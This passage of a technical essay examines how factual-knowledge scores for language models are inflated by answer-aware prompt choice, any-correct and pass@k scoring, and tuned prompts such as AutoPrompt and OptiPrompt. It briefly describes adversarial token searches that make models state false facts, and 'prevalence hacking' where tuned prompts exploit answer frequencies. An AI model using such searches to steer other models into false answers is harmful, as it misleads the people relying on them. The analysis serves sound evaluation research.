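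The correct answer can be scored in two ways. The answer probability is p(y*), the probability of the correct answer y*. The conditional answer probability is p(y*) divided by the total probability of all the options, so it falls when a wrong option becomes more probable. For DirectX, the wordings "developed by" and "created by" give nearly the same answer probability. If "Microsoft" and "Intel" are the only options, the conditional answer probability is 0.24 for "developed by" and 0.52 for "created by".

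If the evaluator reports the answer probability, the correct-answer rule always scores at least as high as the average variant or any other way of choosing among the same variants, because it keeps the variant with the highest p(y*). The same is true of per-relation selection on the facts used for scoring, because the rule then maximises the average that the evaluator reports. With variants A and B, the rule raises the reported score from 0.30 to 0.35 while turning a right answer into a wrong one. It also raises the score for a fact that the model almost certainly does not have. If three wordings give the right answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the average variant scores 0.03 and the rule scores 0.06. The rule's advantage over the average variant in answer probability follows from the definition and is not evidence about the model, whereas any advantage in accuracy has to be found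 by experiment.

Qian and colleagues' work shows how easily the combination arises. They compared ways of evaluating models during training, including one that scores a model with several prompts and keeps the highest score for each task. When the score is the answer probability, this is the correct-answer rule with one prompt per dataset. They judged each set-up by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and kept the models in a stable order. By these criteria, the answer probability did better in 93% of its comparisons with other scores for 26 small models, and in 63% for three larger ones. These are good reasons to use it for tracking training, but the researchers acknowledge that a set-up can meet all three criteria without being the most valid measure of a model's quality.

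The choice can also change which model looks best. In one example, two set-ups both kept the highest score over several prompts, but one used accuracy and the other used answer probability. They ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first by accuracy came last by answer probability. The set-ups also differed in question format and in how they averaged over tasks, so the type of score may explain only part of the reversal.

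## How choosing by the correct answer raises the score

When an evaluator chooses a wording separately for each fact, choosing the one that gives the correct answer the highest probability tends to raise the score for two reasons. The model produces some facts only under certain wordings, and the answer key helps the evaluator find those wordings. But an evaluator who tries enough wordings will also find some where the model guesses correctly without having stored the fact, and these guesses count as much towards the score as stored facts do.

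### Forty prompts per relation

Jiang and colleagues made the classic measurement on BERT. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the wording that links the two into a template. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in ___". They kept the 40 most frequent templates for each relation and used them in three ways on the T-REx facts in LAMA.

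| Method | Uses the tested fact's answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt on separate facts | No | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Weighted ensemble | No | 38.9% | 43.7% |
| Any-correct score | Yes | 50.7% | 54.4% |

The first two methods need other facts with known answers. Jiang and colleagues used about 950 per relation, none of which were in the test. The ensemble gives each prompt a weight, adds up the weighted log probabilities for each candidate answer, and takes the answer with the highest total. (The higher single-prompt scores of 34.1% and 39.4% mentioned earlier come from sets of prompts that drew on LAMA's handwritten templates.)

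For BERT-base, the any-correct score is 19.3 points higher than the best single prompt's score. Jiang and colleagues did not report a score for the correct-answer rule, but it cannot exceed the any-correct score, which is 50.7% with these prompts. They labelled the any-correct score "Oracle" and described it as the upper bound of their prompts' performance. They took the gap between it and the ensemble's score as a sign that there might be better ways to combine prompts. They did not offer it as an estimate of how many facts BERT knows.

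A side experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why the any-correct score would be a poor estimate. They edited their prompts one word at a time, replacing each word with the token that BERT gave the highest probability, given the subjects and correct objects of the separate facts. The any-correct score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, which on its own would suggest that the editing had worked. But the score of the best single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2%, and that of the weighted ensemble fell from 38.1% to 37.5%. Jiang and colleagues suspected that some of the edited prompts had over-fitted to the separate facts, a problem discussed in the next section.

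### Facts that only some wordings retrieve

Some of the 19.3 points must be real, because models sometimes fail to produce answers they have stored. The best recent evidence comes from *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which uses the answer key even more directly than the correct-answer rule does. When a model had answered a question wrongly, Sok, Yeom and colleagues wrote the first token of the correct answer at the start of its reply and let it continue. They left out questions with one-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. Across 16 open-weight models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English trivia and search questions.

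The first token gives away part of the answer. A model that doesn't know where Conti was born, but can list Italian cities, could probably guess the city from "Fl". Sok and colleagues acknowledge this and call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" instead of assuming that the model knew the answers. They then found that the models could answer most of these questions without a cue when they reasoned first, which is hard to explain if the cue had supplied the fact.

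The size of the effect also depended on how highly the model had already ranked the right first token. The cue corrected about two thirds of the errors where that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand. A small change of wording can also correct near misses of the first kind, as "created by" did for DirectX. A search over wordings should therefore find many facts that a single prompt misses, though it also finds answers that are correct by chance.

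### How often guessing succeeds

Suppose a question has K options, the model knows nothing about the answer, and it makes a fresh random guess under each of m prompts. Each guess misses with probability 1 − 1/K. If the guesses are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − 1/K)^m, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/K)^m

With four options and ten prompts, this is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%.

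| Options | 1 prompt | 3 prompts | 10 prompts | 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 58% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3% | 10% | 29% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

An any-correct score of 94% on a four-option test with ten prompts could therefore come from a model with no knowledge of the answers. The risk is much smaller if each question has a thousand equally plausible answers.

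Real prompts do not produce independent guesses. Two paraphrases share most of their words and usually lead to the same answer, and repeating a wrong answer does not improve the chance of finding the correct one. If each of the K options is equally likely to be correct, the chance that at least one prompt gives the correct answer by luck is the number of *different* answers the prompts produce, divided by K. Ten independent guesses among four options produce 3.77 different answers on average, and 3.77/4 is the same 94%. If the ten prompts produce only two different answers, the chance is 50%. If they all agree, it is 25%, the same as for one prompt.

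This also means that an evaluator cannot use more varied prompts to retrieve more of the model's stored facts without getting a wider variety of guesses on facts it has not stored.

On a test with one prompt, evaluators can correct for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). *CLADE* (2026) applies this correction to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, so the corrected estimate is that the model knew about 6% of these facts.

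The same correction works badly for an any-correct score. With four options and ten independent guesses, c is 0.944. A score of 96% then gives an estimate of 29% known, and 97% gives 47%, so a one-point difference that could easily be sampling noise moves the estimate by 18 points. If the guesses are correlated, c is lower than 0.944, and the evaluator has to determine it some other way.

### Four prompts that ignore the subject

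In most factual tests the possible answers are not equally common, which can make things worse. Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the answers in LAMA's native-language relation are French. A prompt may also have an answer prior, meaning that it favours certain answers whatever the subject is. Take an invented model that responds to four prompts about people's native languages like this:

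| Prompt | Answer for every person | Probability | Share of people with this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 0.9 | 45% |
| 2 | English | 0.8 | 20% |
| 3 | German | 0.7 | 10% |
| 4 | Spanish | 0.6 | 5% |

For a native Spanish speaker, the correct-answer rule picks the prompt that makes "Spanish" most probable. This is prompt 4, which gives it a probability of 0.6. The other three prompts can give it at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because the rest of the probability goes to their own top answers. With prompt 4, the model gets the fact right. The rule likewise picks prompt 1 for French speakers, prompt 2 for English speakers and prompt 3 for German speakers, so its score is 45 + 20 + 10 + 5 = 80%.

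The top-token rule picks prompt 1 for everyone because its probability of 0.9 is always the highest. This scores 45%, the same as the best single prompt, while the average variant scores 20%.

The model in this example has no information about any of these people, so shuffling the names in the dataset would leave every score unchanged. The 45% reflects only how common French is, and the other 35 points come from the evaluator, who looked up each person's language and picked the prompt that produces it. A choice among four prompts can convey up to two bits of information about the answer, and a choice among forty can convey more than five.

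Prompts this extreme are probably rare, but milder ones occur in practice. For the religion relation, one of the three most heavily weighted mined prompts in Jiang and colleagues' ensemble was "___ tirthankara [X]". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so this wording probably pushes BERT towards "Jain" or a similar answer for any subject. In an any-correct score, the prompt would then add a correct answer for each Jain in the data, and its wrong answers for everyone else would not lower the score.

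A few very common answers cannot explain most of the 19.3-point gap. Jiang and colleagues also reported a stricter average that gives each distinct answer equal weight, so that French counts no more than Welsh. On this measure, the baseline that always names the most common object drops from 22.0% to 2.2%, but BERT-base still showed a gap of 15.5 points, scoring 20.7% with the best single mined prompt and 36.2% on any-correct. Equal weighting does not entirely remove the credit for fixed guesses, however. For a relation with 150 different answers, about the average in T-REx, forty prompts that each always gave a different one of those answers would still score 40/150, or 27%.

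### When the prompt can be any text

Choosing from a list of forty templates limits how much information about the answer the evaluator can pass to the model, but there is no such limit if the prompt can be any text. The crudest method is to write the answer into the prompt, as in "Dante came from Florence. Dante was born in ___". An automatic search can do much the same with text that looks meaningless to a human reader.

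In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for sequences of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, they found such a sequence more than 97% of the time with all three models they tested.

That figure could partly reflect the models' knowledge of ordinary text. But the search also succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the 75 tokens the model initially ranked highest, and at most one of those is the true continuation. For one model, Falcon-7b, the search reached only 46% of targets drawn from the whole vocabulary. A factual test is closer to the first two cases, though, because the correct answer is usually plausible.

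If the search can make the model give almost any plausible answer, getting the correct one is very little evidence that the model knows it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* with false statements, such as that Adobe created IBM Connections. They used AutoPrompt, an automatic search method, to add five tokens to each question. GPT-2 then gave the false answer for 92% of the statements, LLaMA 2 7B for 88%, GPT-J for 86% and Vicuna for 33%.

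### Restricting the search to paraphrases

The natural response is to allow only wordings that keep the meaning of the question, as Yin and colleagues do when they define a model's "knowledge boundary". A fact lies inside the boundary if the model can answer correctly under at least one such wording. Their formal definition requires the probability of the correct answer to exceed a threshold above one half, and under that condition the correct-answer rule and the any-correct score agree.

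There are too many possible paraphrases to try them all, so the search starts from an ordinary question and changes it in small steps. Each token in a model's input corresponds to a list of numbers, and the search adjusts these numbers to make the correct answer more probable. A penalty meant to preserve the question's meaning grows as the model's internal representation of the new prompt moves away from that of the original. A second penalty keeps the numbers close to those of real tokens, so that the search can turn them back into text.

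They tested it on true facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several paraphrases for each of 38 relations, and on false ones from CounterFact. The results for LLaMA 2 7B were:

| Prompts | True facts elicited | False facts elicited |
|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase at random | 34.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of the dataset's paraphrases | 54.8% | 3.3% |
| Meaning-preserving search | 71.4% | 3.4% |

Counting a success under any paraphrase raises the score by 20 points on the true facts and only 2 on the false ones. The search adds another 17 points on the true facts and almost none on the false ones. These results are good evidence that the restriction works far better than AutoPrompt, and they suggest that chance successes account for only a small part of the gain.

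I put less weight on the second conclusion, because a low rate of luck on false facts does not guarantee a low rate on true ones.

In the four-languages example, suppose each person's false answer is picked at random from the 49 wrong languages in a list of 50. The four prompts would produce the false answer for about 7% of people and the true answer for 80%, although the model knows nothing in either case. The comparison is fair only if the false answers are as common as the true ones. Where the model does know the fact, a false answer also has to rank above the right one, which lowers the rate for false answers further.

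The restriction on meaning is also imperfect. Three students compared a sample of the new prompts with the originals and judged that 80.5% to 86.2% had kept their meaning, depending on the model. Some of the paper's successful examples seem to contain hints. The search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", and the model answered "indigo". Yin and colleagues classify this as leaving the model room to reason, but the words "natural dye" rule out nearly every wrong answer. GPT-2 had the lowest share of prompts that kept their meaning and one of the largest gains, from 18.2% with any paraphrase to 47.7% with the search.

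### Repeated samples instead of repeated wordings

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning have had a similar debate about a score called pass@k. The evaluator draws k random answers from the model to the same prompt and counts the question as solved if any of them is right. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of solving the question is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the guessing formula with p in place of 1/K. Here the draws are independent, so for any p above zero, the score approaches 100% as k grows.

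In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

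The researchers anticipated the objection that correct answers could be luck, so they read the original model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for 5 of 6 problems from a harder competition set.

Others still thought luck was distorting the comparison. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe an original model that reached 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. By the formula, 100 uniform random guesses would reach 97%. They propose counting only questions that a model gets right in at least a set share of its attempts, which raises the question of whether one success should count as knowing. *INFUSER* (2026) also leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons because of luck.

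In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if a second model classified the steps that led to it as correct. Under this criterion, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of the AIME math competition at every number of attempts k up to 1,024.

That remedy depends on the second model detecting bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that it mostly fails to. They changed a number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and kept the final answers the same. The judge model used by Wen and colleagues approved 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals.

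For factual questions, there is often no reasoning to check. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports pass@k on three sets of factual questions for models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had a clear lead up to 64 attempts, but it narrowed towards 256. The paper's interpretation is that training makes it easier for the model to recall facts it had already stored. That may well be right, but the narrowing alone is weak evidence for it, since lucky guesses would also bring the two scores together at large k.

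## When prompts tuned on known answers learn the answers

An evaluator can use known answers without looking up the answer to the fact under test by tuning one prompt per relation on some facts, then scoring the model only on held-out facts. Jiang and colleagues chose their best single prompts this way, and later researchers did the same with far more powerful searches. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this method isn't safe. They give the usual reason for thinking it is, which is that learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone work out where John Donne was born. But facts of the same relation have enough in common that a prompt tuned on some of them can get others right, even if the model has stored nothing.

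### What the tuning facts reveal about other facts

The simplest pattern is that some answers are very common. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions in the continent relation, and French to 60% of those about native languages, so anyone who has seen a few hundred of these facts can do well on the rest by always giving the most common answer. Some answers can also be guessed from the name in the question. The BMW M Coupe is made by BMW, and an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

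Zhong and colleagues measured how many of LAMA's questions such patterns can answer without a language model. They used two simple programs, which both learned from about 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. The first always gave each relation's most common answer in the tuning facts and scored 17.3%. The 22.0% baseline mentioned earlier is higher because it uses the most common answers in LAMA itself. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer, and it scored 24.6%. It got 62.0% on manufacturers and 59.6% on memberships, where the first program got 8.9% and 2.2%. It got only 0.3% on capitals, since one country's capital doesn't help predict another's.

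BERT-base scores 31.1% with handwritten templates, so a program that has never read a sentence comes within seven points of it.

### How AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt tune a prompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, left the wording to an algorithm. It works on one relation at a time:

1. Start with the subject, five or seven placeholder tokens and the blank.
2. Pick one of the placeholders. On a batch of tuning facts, compute the gradient, which shows how small changes to that token's numerical representation would affect the log probability of the correct answers.
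3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary in that position, and shortlist the most promising ones.
4. Run the model with each shortlisted token on another batch of facts, and keep the token that makes the correct answers most probable.
5. Repeat, checking progress on a separate set of facts, and return the best prompt found along the way.

The results are rarely readable. For the positions that people have held, one of them is "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___".

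OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. BERT-base turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers, and OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly while leaving the model's own parameters alone. A prompt of five vectors therefore has 3,840 adjustable numbers. The best-scoring version starts from the handwritten template. For "[X] is ___ citizen", it takes the vectors for "is" and "citizen" and improves them by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce the loss

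L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(y* | x, t), summed over all facts (x, y*) in D

where D is the set of tuning facts for the relation (800 of them, with another 200 for checking progress) and t is the prompt. The loss falls as the correct answers become more probable. Both methods thus follow the correct-answer rule for a whole relation, except that they average the logarithm of the probability and search a vastly larger set of prompts.

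A prompt can reduce this loss just by matching how often each answer occurs in the tuning facts. Suppose the model has no information about the subjects, so with a given prompt it assigns answer y the same probability q(y) for every subject. If f(y) is the share of tuning facts with answer y, the loss is −Σ f(y) log q(y), which is smallest when q(y) = f(y) for every answer.

Suppose that, in an invented relation, 60% of people speak French and 40% English. A prompt that gives "French" a probability of 0.1 and "English" 0.9 has a loss of 1.42 and scores 40%. Tuning can move the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the loss to 0.67 and raises the score to 60%. The score on held-out facts rises just as much if they have the same mix of languages. Holding out facts therefore protects against a prompt that memorises individual answers, but not against one that learns how common each answer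 is.

Shin and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and barred proper nouns, and any correct answer to a tuning fact, from the prompt. But a prompt can favour an answer without containing it. The prompt with "consecrated" makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in LAMA's test of that relation. Zhong and colleagues found five more relations where AutoPrompt's prompts produce the most common answer over 95% of the time. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, and suggest rebalancing the tuning data.

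A less powerful search can find such prompts too. For the same relation, Jiang and colleagues' method changed "[X] has the position of ___" to "[X] has the position of a ___". BERT's share of "bishop" answers then rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, although bishops make up only 27.3% of the data, and its accuracy doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%.

### Tuning a network with random weights

The prompts of Jiang and colleagues, which later papers call LPAQA, scored 34.1% on LAMA. AutoPrompt scored 42.2% when Zhong and colleagues ran its published prompts, and OptiPrompt scored 48.6%. Shin and colleagues, who developed AutoPrompt, concluded from their own result that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

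To test this reading, Zhong and colleagues ran the same tuning on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network has learned nothing from text, so any right answers beyond chance must come from the tuning facts. Averaged over the 41 relations, OptiPrompt scored about 17%, and nearly all of its right answers came from repeating the most common answer. It scored about 20% in a second control, which randomised only the vectors that represent tokens and kept the rest of BERT.

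AutoPrompt got 0% on the random network and about 4% in the second control. These low scores don't rule out that its prompts learned answers from the tuning facts, because a trained model is much easier to steer than a random one, and AutoPrompt found the "bishop" prompt on the trained BERT. The control can therefore miss much of what a prompt has learned. An evaluator also can't subtract 17 from 48.6 to find out how much BERT has stored, since BERT may well have stored many of the facts that are also easy to guess.

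The control is more useful for comparing models. On a slightly smaller set of facts, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with BERT-large and 50.8% with BERT-base. With random weights, BERT-large scored slightly lower than BERT-base (19.3% and 19.9%), so BERT-large's lead with trained weights probably does not come from picking up patterns in the tuning facts better.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA by whether a model could predict the answer from the tuning facts. They called a fact easy if naive Bayes got it right, or if a randomised BERT did after they trained the whole network, not just a prompt, on the tuning facts. The randomised BERT had either random token vectors or random parameters throughout. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

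| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 17.5 points on all facts, 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Its lead on hard facts is therefore about half its overall lead, while AutoPrompt's is about a fifth (2.4 points against 11.1). Hard facts make up 69% of the benchmark but, going by the results for each relation, account for only about 5 of OptiPrompt's 17.5 points.

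The relation for players' positions is the clearest case of a score that reflects almost no knowledge. The handwritten template, "[X] plays in ___ position", scored 0.5%. AutoPrompt raised this to 41.7% with a prompt that makes BERT answer "midfielder" for nearly everyone, so it got every easy fact right and every hard fact wrong. OptiPrompt also scores 41.7% on a network with random weights. Shin and colleagues had singled out this relation as one where AutoPrompt, their method, does especially well, and noted that the prompt contained words related to sports.

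Tuning clearly helped on citizenship. The handwritten template, "[X] is ___ citizen", scored 0% because it calls for an adjective, while the listed answers are country names. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT answered "Danish". On the hard facts of this relation, LPAQA scored 31.9%, OptiPrompt 39.0% and AutoPrompt 43.1%. The original 0% is therefore not good evidence that BERT had no information about anyone's citizenship.

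Zhong and colleagues defend OptiPrompt on these grounds. It beats AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 points on hard ones, so they conclude that it is better both at learning from the tuning facts and at retrieving what the model has stored. In one of their examples, the model is asked where Francis Hagerup worked. It answers "London" with the handwritten and LPAQA prompts, "Copenhagen" with AutoPrompt and, correctly, "Oslo" with OptiPrompt. Calderon and colleagues likewise suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that otherwise seem accessible only from a model's internal activity.

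However, Zhong and colleagues caution that there may be ways to predict the hard facts from the tuning data too. The programs that define the easy subset get all their information about names from the tuning facts, but BERT was also trained on a great deal of other text and may associate "Hagerup" with Norway. If tuning also makes BERT favour capital cities, "Oslo" is a good guess even if it has stored nothing about the person. The split can also err in the other direction, since BERT may really have stored that BMW makes the BMW E9, which counts as easy. The 8.7 points are a reasonable estimate of OptiPrompt's real advantage, but not a guaranteed minimum.

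### Removing the subject

A more direct way to measure what a prompt contributes is to remove the subject and see what the model still predicts. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin et al., 2021) replaced the name with a second blank, as in "___ was born in ___", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the final blank. Because the prompt no longer names anyone, these probabilities are its answer prior.

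The WIKI-UNI dataset has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer in a relation is equally common. BERT's answers to full WIKI-UNI questions had a correlation above 0.6 with the answer priors in more than half of the relations. Its five most frequent predictions in a relation covered 52% of the questions on average, while the five most frequent correct answers covered 8%. BERT-large's accuracy with handwritten templates was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

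Cao and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that LAMA scores mainly measure how well a prompt fits the dataset's answers. Some of the fall in accuracy on a balanced dataset may reflect real gaps in BERT's knowledge, because such a dataset has more rare answers, and BERT's training text probably contained less about the people and places they belong to. A correlation between overall frequencies also doesn't show that the subject had no influence on individual answers.

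In one of their examples, the "better" prompt for the city where a person worked asks where the person was born. "[X] used to work in ___" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in ___" scored 40.3%. The second prompt asks the wrong question, but its answer prior is much closer to the distribution of correct answers.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, turned the subject-removal test into a score. For each prompt, they found BERT-base's most probable answer without a subject and gave that answer to every question. They then tried to remove the answer prior from the model's ordinary predictions. BERT represents the blank as a vector just before it predicts a token. They computed this vector with and without the subject, subtracted the no-subject vector from the other, and used the difference to predict the answer.

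| Prompts | Favourite answer every time | Ordinary score | After subtracting the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% |

(The ordinary scores for handwritten templates and LPAQA are higher than before partly because Xu and colleagues ranked only answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace.)

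Subtracting the prior shrinks OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates from 12.6 points to 1.7, but it could overcorrect. If most people in a dataset speak French, a model has sound evidence for favouring "French" when it is uncertain. The subtraction can also replace a correct answer the model had stored with a wrong one. On WIKI-UNI, where favouring one answer gains almost nothing, OptiPrompt leads by 3.1 points without any correction. With BERT-large, its lead on LAMA is still 6.4 points after the correction. OptiPrompt therefore seems to retrieve somewhat more than a handwritten template, but its advantage is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

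Before the correction, BERT answered "Intel" to both "iChat is developed by ___" and "Digital Negative is developed by ___". Afterwards, it correctly answered "Apple" and "Adobe". The wording "is developed by" seems to bias BERT towards "Intel", which would explain why BERT chose "Intel" over "Microsoft" for DirectX.

Masking the subject does not detect guesses based on the subject's name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, instead used invented people, whose details no model can have stored. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models still gave thousands of answers that stayed the same across most rewordings, apparently based on cues such as a Korean-sounding name. The researchers also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, taken from other researchers' work on how models recall facts, and judged that 510 of these answers probably relied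 on such shortcuts.

### Newer models

Few published studies repeat these controls on current generative models, and none seems to repeat the full study by Zhong and colleagues, with tuned prompts, random weights and a hard subset. The closest is a small test by Xu and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, which is now an old model. Subtracting the prior lowered the model's LAMA score with handwritten templates from 51.9% to 48.4% and raised its WIKI-UNI score from 27.5% to 31.9%. This suggests that answer priors affect larger generative models too, but the test did not include AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt.

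Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, found that mined prompts did worse than handwritten ones on four open-weight generative models, retrieving 32% of facts on average against 45%. They warn that a search can also favour wordings that narrow the range of possible answers. In earlier work on positions held, for example, "[X] is elected ___" did better than "[X] has the position of ___", perhaps because "elected" rules out jobs like professor.

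Their alternative replaces the wording with a list of many subjects and their answers, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", which the model continues. This method retrieved 61%. Wu and colleagues argue that this design rules out over-fitting, but a list of examples can still reveal which answers are common. If most of the people listed speak French, the model can infer that as easily as a tuned prompt can encode it.

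The random-weight result has a modern counterpart outside factual questions. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts made of vectors, as OptiPrompt does, on small networks that predict coin flips. Tuning made even untrained Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots, predict well. But in the same experiments, no prompt could make a network trained on coins of every bias predict optimally when the coin always had one of two particular biases.

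Developers now usually tune chatbot prompts by showing a language model which answers were wrong and having it rewrite the instructions in ordinary English. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested such methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with expert-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In one control, they supplied wrong answers during tuning. This should have made the prompts worse if tuning depended on the answers, but they found no significant drop in test accuracy. They also found no over-fitting after ten passes through the same 30 questions. Their explanation is that tuning mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step. Some of the comparisons had only five runs per method and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

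One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts nevertheless exploited the distribution of correct answers, as AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt did. In the logic puzzles, "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the model gave it too often. The tuned prompt included the false claim that these puzzles always have definite answers, which raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

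Tuning can also leak answers more directly if the program that writes the prompts has access to the answers. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system that tunes guidelines for a model that writes prompts. Without a penalty for leakage, the system drifted towards guidelines that led the model to include the reference answer in the prompt, and a few prompts copied the answer word for word.

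Testing on held-out questions would expose a prompt that contains one question's answer, but not a prompt that exploits how common each answer is. *TextReg* (2026) similarly argues that tuned prompts in general may keep working on new questions from the same source while doing worse on related tasks. For factual tests, the simplest way to change the source is to use a dataset like WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations but a different mix of answers.

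## What choosing by the most confident prompt measures

The top-token rule does not use the answer key, so it cannot pass answers to the model the way a tuned prompt can. It relies on the assumption that a model gives its top token a higher probability when it has stored the fact. This is true often enough for the rule to be useful in many experiments, but a wording can also raise the top token's probability for reasons unrelated to the fact.

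### Why confidence can indicate knowledge

Training pushes a model to match its probabilities to how likely each continuation is. If the training text often places Dante's birth in Florence, the model learns to give "Florence" most of the probability. For a person who never appears in that text, the probability should spread over many cities.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how well this works on factual questions. They gave three open-weight chat models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and looked at the probabilities for the first token of each answer. Their confidence score is

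1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p log p

Here K is 100, and the sum runs over the 100 most probable tokens after rescaling. H is their entropy, so the score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally probable. On average, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that needs much more computation, which samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning, reached 79%.

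That is good evidence that confidence helps to distinguish questions a model can answer from questions it can't. But the top-token rule uses confidence to compare answers to the same question, as in Xi and colleagues' work, which is harder.

Even across questions, how well confidence predicts a correct answer depends on the relation. *Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) sorted BERT's answers to LAMA questions by the probability of the top token. BERT-base had similar accuracy on capitals (62%) and on the languages people used (65%). Its ten most confident answers about capitals were all correct, each with a probability above 99%, but four of its ten most confident answers about languages were wrong. The most confident answer about languages was "Latin", at 61%, for Adrianus Valerius, who spoke Dutch, followed by "Arabic" for Muhammad Ali.

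They also averaged the error rate while working down each list from the most confident answer to the least. The average was 12% for capitals and 28% for languages. A random order would have given about 38% and 35%, so confidence was very informative about capitals and only slightly informative about languages.

### Confidence that comes from the wording

An answer prior is the most obvious source of misplaced confidence. In another part of LAMA, Yoshikawa and Okazaki looked at BERT-base's hundred most confident answers for each relation. For year of birth, 47 were 1979 and 33 were 1944. For place of death, 38 were Paris and 32 were Rome.

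Four more of the answers for place of death were "infancy" and three were "office". Both words fit after "died in", but neither is a place. An evaluator who chooses the most confident prompt may therefore prefer "[X] died in ___" to a wording that only a place can complete, because the model is confident in a word that doesn't answer the question. The correct-answer rule is less prone to this problem because it compares only the probabilities of the right answer.

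One remedy is to subtract the probability that the same answer gets when the prompt has no subject. In the earlier example, the wording that gives "London" a probability of 0.9 for everyone would have a corrected confidence of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so almost any wording that responds to the subject would score higher. When Yoshikawa and Okazaki used this correction to sort BERT-base's answers on T-REx, the average error rate fell only from 47.8% to 47.2%. But they used one template per relation and did not test a choice between wordings with very different priors, where the correction might help more.

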